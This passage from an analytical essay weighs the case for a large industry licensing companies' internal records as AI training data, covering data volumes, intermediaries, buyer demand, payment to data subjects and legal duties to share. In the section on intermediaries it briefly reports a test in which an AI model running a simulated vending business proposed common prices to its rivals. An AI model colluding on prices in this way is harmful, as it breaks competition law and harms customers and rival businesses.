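Archives also vary greatly in quality. Nick Heiner, who leads the work on gyms at Surge AI, a data firm, told *MIT Technology Review* that one company's chats can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars together if the conversations are varied and in-depth. Buyers can hardly judge this without reading the messages, but privacy safeguards are meant to restrict that access.

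Experts who spoke to Law360 for *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* doubted that Spirit's data would be very useful to a buyer if privacy safeguards removed too much of it. In the login example, Zoë's name could safely be replaced with another accented name, but replacing it with "Person 12" would hide the accent that caused the fault. Deleting the whole chat would keep the ticket and the repair but lose the engineers' reasoning.

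Futurism asks whether an AI model should learn business from failed companies. This concern matters less for routine work. Spirit's engineers probably fixed login pages much as engineers do at profitable airlines, and tests can check whether a code change works. It matters more for pricing or strategy, where the records show what managers decided but seldom whether a different decision would have worked better. SimpleClosure's archives are also limited because they come from start-ups. An agent trained mainly on them would learn from many small software teams and very few hospitals, factories or town councils.

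## The argument for a data-licensing industry

One person involved in brokers' pitches for internal records told *WIRED* that selling such data would become a more common source of company revenue than advertising, according to Newsroom America. The argument that licensing could grow into a large industry has five premises:

1. Companies hold a large stock of useful data that they do not trade.
2. Data is nonrival, so wider use would create more value than it destroys.
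3. The main obstacles are transaction costs, such as finding a buyer and agreeing on terms, and intermediaries can lower them.
4. Buyers will keep paying, although they could use substitutes.
5. The gains outweigh the harm to data subjects and to competition.

The first four are about whether the industry will grow, and the fifth is about whether governments should welcome it. To give a sense of what "large" means, ten companies the size of Verisk, the insurance data firm, would have combined revenue of about $30 billion a year.

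### How much of the untraded data is useful

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes the boldest claim about the amount of untraded data. The largest training set IFP found was Meta's, at about 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. The world has digitised an estimated 180 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so by these figures the world's data is a billion times larger than Meta's training set, far more than the million in the title. IFP concludes that data is not scarce but that AI developers lack access to it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas similarly estimate that the leading models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data.

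Both comparisons are in bytes, and IFP does not estimate what share of the data would be useful. Its figure closely matches a well-known forecast by the market research firm IDC for the data that people and machines would create or copy during 2025. Such a count includes a film again each time someone streams it. IDC also estimated that less than 2% of the data created or copied in 2020 was still in storage a year later. Much of what remains is probably video, backups and machine logs.

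Will DePue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that the public has written only about 300 trillion tokens of useful text. Spirit Airlines' 600 million emails and chat records would contain 30 billion tokens if they averaged 50 each, so 10,000 archives of that size would match the public text. Spirit had about 17,000 staff when it closed, so 10,000 companies of its size would employ 170 million people, or roughly the whole American workforce. Developers would be glad to double their supply of text by licensing all those archives, but the gain would be far less than a millionfold increase.

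IFP has a better argument about quality. Hospitals and banks keep checking their records because they depend on them, so even a small fraction of those records could be valuable for specialised AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* expects a period when AI becomes expert in thousands of specific fields by learning from data about each one. A hospital's 50,000 scans of rare conditions might take up five terabytes, a tiny share of a total measured in zettabytes, but no amount of web text would replace them.

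The premise is therefore plausible for certain records but unproven for most. Sales so far suggest that most archives are worth little to outsiders. A forecast by SimpleClosure, which sells the records of closed start-ups, implies an average of $50,000 per sale. At that price, an industry of $30 billion a year would need 600,000 sales a year. Companies with unusual data would have to earn far more than that average, or sell updates every year as Verisk's contributors do.

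### Whether wider use creates more value than it destroys

AlphaFold2 is one of the clearest cases of gains from pooling data. It was the first AI model to predict protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and it was trained on the Protein Data Bank. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), thousands of researchers spent 50 years building that collection, which holds the results of more than 200,000 experiments. No single laboratory could have produced enough data to train the model, and each laboratory that contributed kept its own results.

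But the Protein Data Bank does not license anything. Researchers deposit their results because journals and funders require it, and anyone may download them for free. The example supports the claim that wide use of data is valuable, but it also shows that data can be widely used without an industry that charges for access.

Charging for access also gives up some of the gain. Suppose the lift company's repair reports are worth 100, 40 and 10 to three firms. If the company has to set one price, it earns 100 by selling only to the first firm, 80 by charging 40 to two firms, or 30 by charging 10 to all three. It charges 100, and the other two firms go without reports that would have been worth a combined 50 to them and cost nothing to copy. The company could recover most of this loss by charging each firm a different price, if it knew what the reports were worth to each and could stop the firms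 from reselling them.

Buyers will also pay extra for exclusive access to data. Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, consulted 18 people who build or buy the simulated workplaces in which developers train agents. Two founders independently told them that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Only about five companies do most of the buying, according to the feature *Feeding the machine*. A seller can therefore earn about as much from one exclusive sale as from selling to every large developer, and has only one contract to negotiate and enforce. Sellers of archives probably face a similar choice, although archives, unlike simulated workplaces, aren't made for sale.

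The gains from wide use can also go to people who have no say in the decision. The parcel company was right to refuse its rival, although customers would have gained more than the two companies lost. The premise is false for data that loses value as more buyers get it, such as a trading signal. It is probably true for most other data, but holders have no reason to license unless they can collect enough of the gain.

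### Whether intermediaries can remove the obstacles

If a broker did all the preparation for free, the engineering firm's minimum price for its emails and tickets would fall from $350,000 to $200,000. The remaining $200,000 covers the expected loss from a customer who might leave, and it is still five times what the failed crypto start-up hoped to get for its records. For a company with customers to lose, transaction costs may be a smaller obstacle than the risk of losing them.

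IFP's own explanation for the lack of trade supports the same conclusion. It argues that "information markets are failed markets" because each buyer receives a copy and can then compete with the seller for the next sale. It adds that Meta, Apple and Google tend not to sell the data they collect. Those companies employ plenty of lawyers and engineers, so the expense of making a deal can hardly be what stops them.

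IFP's remedy is attribution-based control, which would let each data owner decide which of an AI system's answers may draw on its data, and let each user decide which sources an answer may draw on. The system would keep each owner's contribution in a separate part of the model, as FlexOlmo does, and run it on chips that hide the contents from their operators. Owners could then charge for each use of their data. IFP wants the US government to fund the work through DARPA, its defence research agency.

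This would address the loss of control, which brokers mostly don't. The extra computation it would require is harder to judge. IFP compares it to the encryption that ordinary websites use, which is plausible for the protected chips. But IFP also relies on computing with data that stays encrypted, which has typically been thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. And owners that can refuse uses by competitors will do so. Tesla might let a mapping company's answers draw on its driving data, but it would still refuse Waymo.

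Software agents could lower the cost of small deals, as Jurcys and Fenwick propose, but they can also fail to agree where people would have reached a deal. If an owner's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, and a buyer's agent stops negotiating after two, they will never agree. If a dozen buyers ask for the same article at once, the owner's agent may treat this as high demand and raise its price until all of them leave. Jurcys and Fenwick also describe a February 2026 test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals. Agents acting for publishers or developers might do the same.

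A chain of intermediaries can reduce the quality of the data. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes an order for training data worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through several subcontractors. The price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The suppliers prepared about 5% of the items carefully and padded out the rest.

Developers in China have responded by testing each supplier's data. They train a model with and without the data, compare the results, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. This gives a firm that wants repeat orders a strong reason to be honest. A company that sells its archive once has no later orders to lose, so the buyer would have to run the test before paying. The company would then have to trust the buyer with the archive during the test.

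Intermediaries can expand the trade in data when its holders have little to fear from the buyer, but many of the most valuable datasets do not meet that condition.

### Whether buyers will keep paying for archives

AI developers spend a lot on data, but most of what they buy appears to be new. There are no good statistics on this spending, but *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates of more than $10 billion in 2025 from investors and people in the trade. Brokers cite a much higher figure, $45 billion, in their pitches.

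The accounts of individual suppliers are firmer evidence. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that build large AI models. Mercor took in about as much every 15 days as News Corp's licence with OpenAI brings in each year. Surge AI, a competitor, took in about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a *Forbes* figure that Huxiu repeats.

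Developers pay high prices for expertise, partly because experts can explain the reasoning that old records usually leave out. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Simulated workplaces are the other large expense. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Each practice task for the agent usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and ordinary office work is one of the fastest-growing kinds of task. Some developers now build the workplaces themselves, which avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps their plans private.

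A third substitute is synthetic data, which a model generates. IFP dismisses it as a compressed form of the data the model learned from. That fairly describes text that a model writes freely, but it is less accurate for a simulated workplace, where a program can check the agent's answer and so provide information the model did not have. Spending on synthetic data goes mostly to computing time, so it rarely shows up in estimates of the data market.

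An archive can still be useful to a developer that relies on simulated workplaces, because it supplies raw material for the tasks. Suppose it takes $1,000 of an engineer's time to invent a realistic lift fault and a way to check the repair, but only $600 if a real report provides the fault and the solution. The archive then saves $400 a task, so a developer that wants 1,000 tasks would pay up to $400,000 for it, and one that wants 100 would pay up to $40,000. On this view, demand for archives depends on how many tasks developers build and how much work real records save on each one.

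That saving may shrink. According to Barber and Denain, a developer may discard a task once its model succeeds about 70% of the time, and move on to harder ones. The routine tickets that fill most companies' archives would then lose their value first, while companies with long, complicated cases could keep charging for longer. DePue argues that developers are already running out of hard tasks, which would also favour companies with complicated cases.

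In China, too, demand is strong but volume is limited. Another Huxiu article, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a real person used a product, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complicated piece of work. The founder of a profitable app with a lot of such data asked a friend at the AI developer DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. The founder was tempted. But the first Huxiu article puts China's core budget for high-end data at only one to two billion yuan, which would buy at most a million records at 2,000 yuan each.

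Chinese developers also buy abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. This money, too, mainly pays for people's work on data, and it is unclear how much, if any, pays for archives.

Developers could spend more on data if they expected a benefit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Daniel Kang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computing. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on simulated workplaces. The estimates probably differ because Kang looks at training a model, while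 Barber and Denain count all the computing a developer uses for research.

Businesses other than AI developers may become buyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which summarises the same financial documents, reports that Mercor expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), an announcement by Mercor's chief executive, describes companies that take a freely available model and train it further for their own work. It accompanied a $750 million investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion. A company that trains its own model on its own records needs help with the work but has no reason to license the records to anyone. The market for preparing data could therefore grow quickly while the market for licensing it stayed small.

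The evidence strongly supports continued spending on data in general. The evidence for spending on companies' archives consists mainly of small sales, a few large bids and brokers' forecasts. The argument for a large industry depends on real records being better than commissioned ones for some important task, and no developer has published a test of whether they are.

### Who gets paid, and who bears the harm

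Jia and colleagues give the most detailed account of who gains from data deals. Of the 73 public deals they collected, 26 concerned news, 16 images, 15 academic work and 14 user-written content. Among the deals that shared revenue with the people who produced the data, the only disclosed sum was $2,500. Disclosed sums in the other deals totaled $677.3 million.

The striking contrast rests on limited data. The $677.3 million comes from 15 deals, and 57 of the 73 disclosed no sum. The $2,500 may also be a payment for a single book, since Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that HarperCollins splits its $5,000 a title equally with the author. If so, the comparison sets one author's fee against the totals that whole companies received. Intermediaries surely still keep most of the money, but their share can't be calculated from this sample.

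Jia and colleagues argue that the low payments sustain themselves. Once a dataset loses the record of who produced it, its producers cannot bargain. The intermediary then sells it for a lump sum, after which nobody has a financial reason to keep better records. Jia and colleagues propose a system that would match datasets to tasks through small trial runs, track where each item came from and pay according to measured use. The system would need a reliable way to measure each item's contribution, which existing methods do not provide for large models.

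Bargaining has so far worked better than measuring how much data contributes to a model. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* get 25% of its revenue from AI licences, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure. Setting this share did not require working out which articles had improved a model.

People who make data to order do much better than people whose old messages are sold. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. Mercor's contractors also know what their work is for and can turn it down, while employees of a company that sells its chats often have no such choice.

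Intermediaries also create a risk by gathering many people's data in one place. Mercor suffered a breach in March 2026 that, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛*, involved four terabytes of data and led to class actions. Mercor also lost its business with Meta because of the breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Even when customers leave after a breach, the people in the files cannot take their details back.

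Nobody has measured the total harm or the total gain from data licensing, so the claim that the gain outweighs the harm is a judgement. The claim is easy to accept for readings from a lift motor, which describe a machine. Repair reports may name an engineer or a tenant, so they need a little cleaning. Staff emails are the hardest case, because the benefit is uncertain and the employees who wrote them bear a risk while someone else collects the fee.

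### Whether only the richest developers could afford licences

Licence fees may also protect the largest AI developers from competition. OpenAI, its partner Microsoft, Google and Perplexity made more than 40% of the purchases that Jia and colleagues list. Smaller firms may have been unable to pay for the data, but they may also have bought it privately, used free data or not needed any.

The worry is that licensing costs would burden small companies more than large ones. If a full set of licences cost $500 million a year, that would be a little over 1% of Anthropic's current annualised spending on computing, but ten times the whole budget of a start-up with $50 million. Exclusive deals would make this worse, since they cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones and would mostly go to the richest bidders.

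How much this harms competition depends on what small developers could use otherwise. If courts required licences for public text, start-ups would lose something they can now copy for free. A market in internal records takes nothing from them, because they would have no access to those records without a licence. Holders could also charge small developers less, for example by setting the fee at 1% of revenue. A start-up could pay that, and a large developer would still pay far more.

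Free data helps small developers most. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the federal government should prepare its own records for AI training through a "U.S. Data Accelerator". This would add to the supply of data without developers having to negotiate for every dataset. Government records cover weather, patents and public health far better than they cover how a clerk deals with a wrong invoice, so they would replace some private archives and leave others as valuable as before.

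The small number of buyers also weakens sellers' bargaining position. Some data holders will decide that licensing is not worth the work at the prices offered, which would leave developers with less data.

### Forms the industry could take

Each way of organising the trade deals with some of these problems and leaves others:

| Form | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Finding buyers, cleaning records and checking rights | Fear of helping a competitor; little say for data subjects |
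| Contributory database | Fear that competitors will see individual records | Persuading the first and largest contributors to join |
| Collective licence | Thousands of separate negotiations | Dividing the money, and owners who stay out |
| Exchange | Finding a partner and agreeing on standard terms | Judging quality and preventing resale |
| Legal duty to share | The holder's refusal | Weaker incentive to collect data; judging quality |

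A broker suits a company that will sell its data only once. The broker can buy archives outright and bear the risk that nobody wants them, which a small holder may not be able to afford. If a broker buys 20 archives for $40,000 each, it spends $800,000, and it makes a profit of $100,000 if three developers each pay $300,000 for the set. Developers also have some reason to believe a broker's description of its data, because the broker wants to sell to them again.

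A contributory database works when the contributors want the combined result. Software suppliers that train AI on all their customers' records create a similar pool, often without asking the customers to agree to it. Frawley (2026), in *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*, warns companies that their data could soon improve competitors' tools. Insurers accept that risk because they know what their competitors will see and they use the results themselves. Software suppliers could offer their customers the same terms.

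Collective licences fit published work, where many owners hold the same kind of right in the same kind of material. One fee for a whole repertoire would also spare a start-up the cost of hundreds of contracts. Companies' internal records are poorly suited to collective licensing because each archive is different, holds other people's confidential material and needs its own cleaning. A collecting society could not license a thousand such archives under one standard licence.

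Company shares are a closer precedent for data exchanges than grain, which supporters often cite. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe how listing requirements and accounting standards turned nineteenth-century railways, which had little in common, into shares that strangers could trade. A data exchange could similarly require sellers to publish an audited account of a dataset's origin, permissions and errors. That would help with quality but would not produce a market price, because a dataset's value depends on the buyer, whereas a share pays the same dividend to every owner.

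Only a legal duty to share data can override a company's refusal. The European Union has long required carmakers to give independent garages repair and maintenance information. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends the idea to connected products of all kinds, including cars, tractors and lifts with sensors. Users can get, free of charge, the data their product generates, and can tell the manufacturer to pass it to a firm of their choice. The manufacturer may charge that firm reasonable compensation.

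Suppose an office block has a lift whose sensors report to the manufacturer. The owner can have the readings sent to an independent repair firm, which can compete with the manufacturer for the maintenance contract. The repair firm may not use the readings to develop a rival lift, which preserves some of the manufacturer's incentive to install sensors. The manufacturer can also insist on measures to protect its trade secrets.

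This is close to the arrangement that did best in practice in Jones and Tonetti's model, where customers control the data and can supply it to competing firms. But the model leaves out the difficulty of getting customers' agreement. An AI developer that wants readings from 10,000 lifts needs the consent of their owners, who may number in the thousands and each gain little from agreeing. An intermediary would have to sign them up, and would face the same cold-start problem as anyone building a contributory database.

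The Data Act also does not cover most of the data in the AI market. It applies to what a product records while someone uses it, so it excludes the manufacturer's emails, support tickets and repair manuals. Extending the duty to those would force companies to hand over other people's confidential information along with their own, and staff would probably write fewer messages if they knew that outsiders could demand them.
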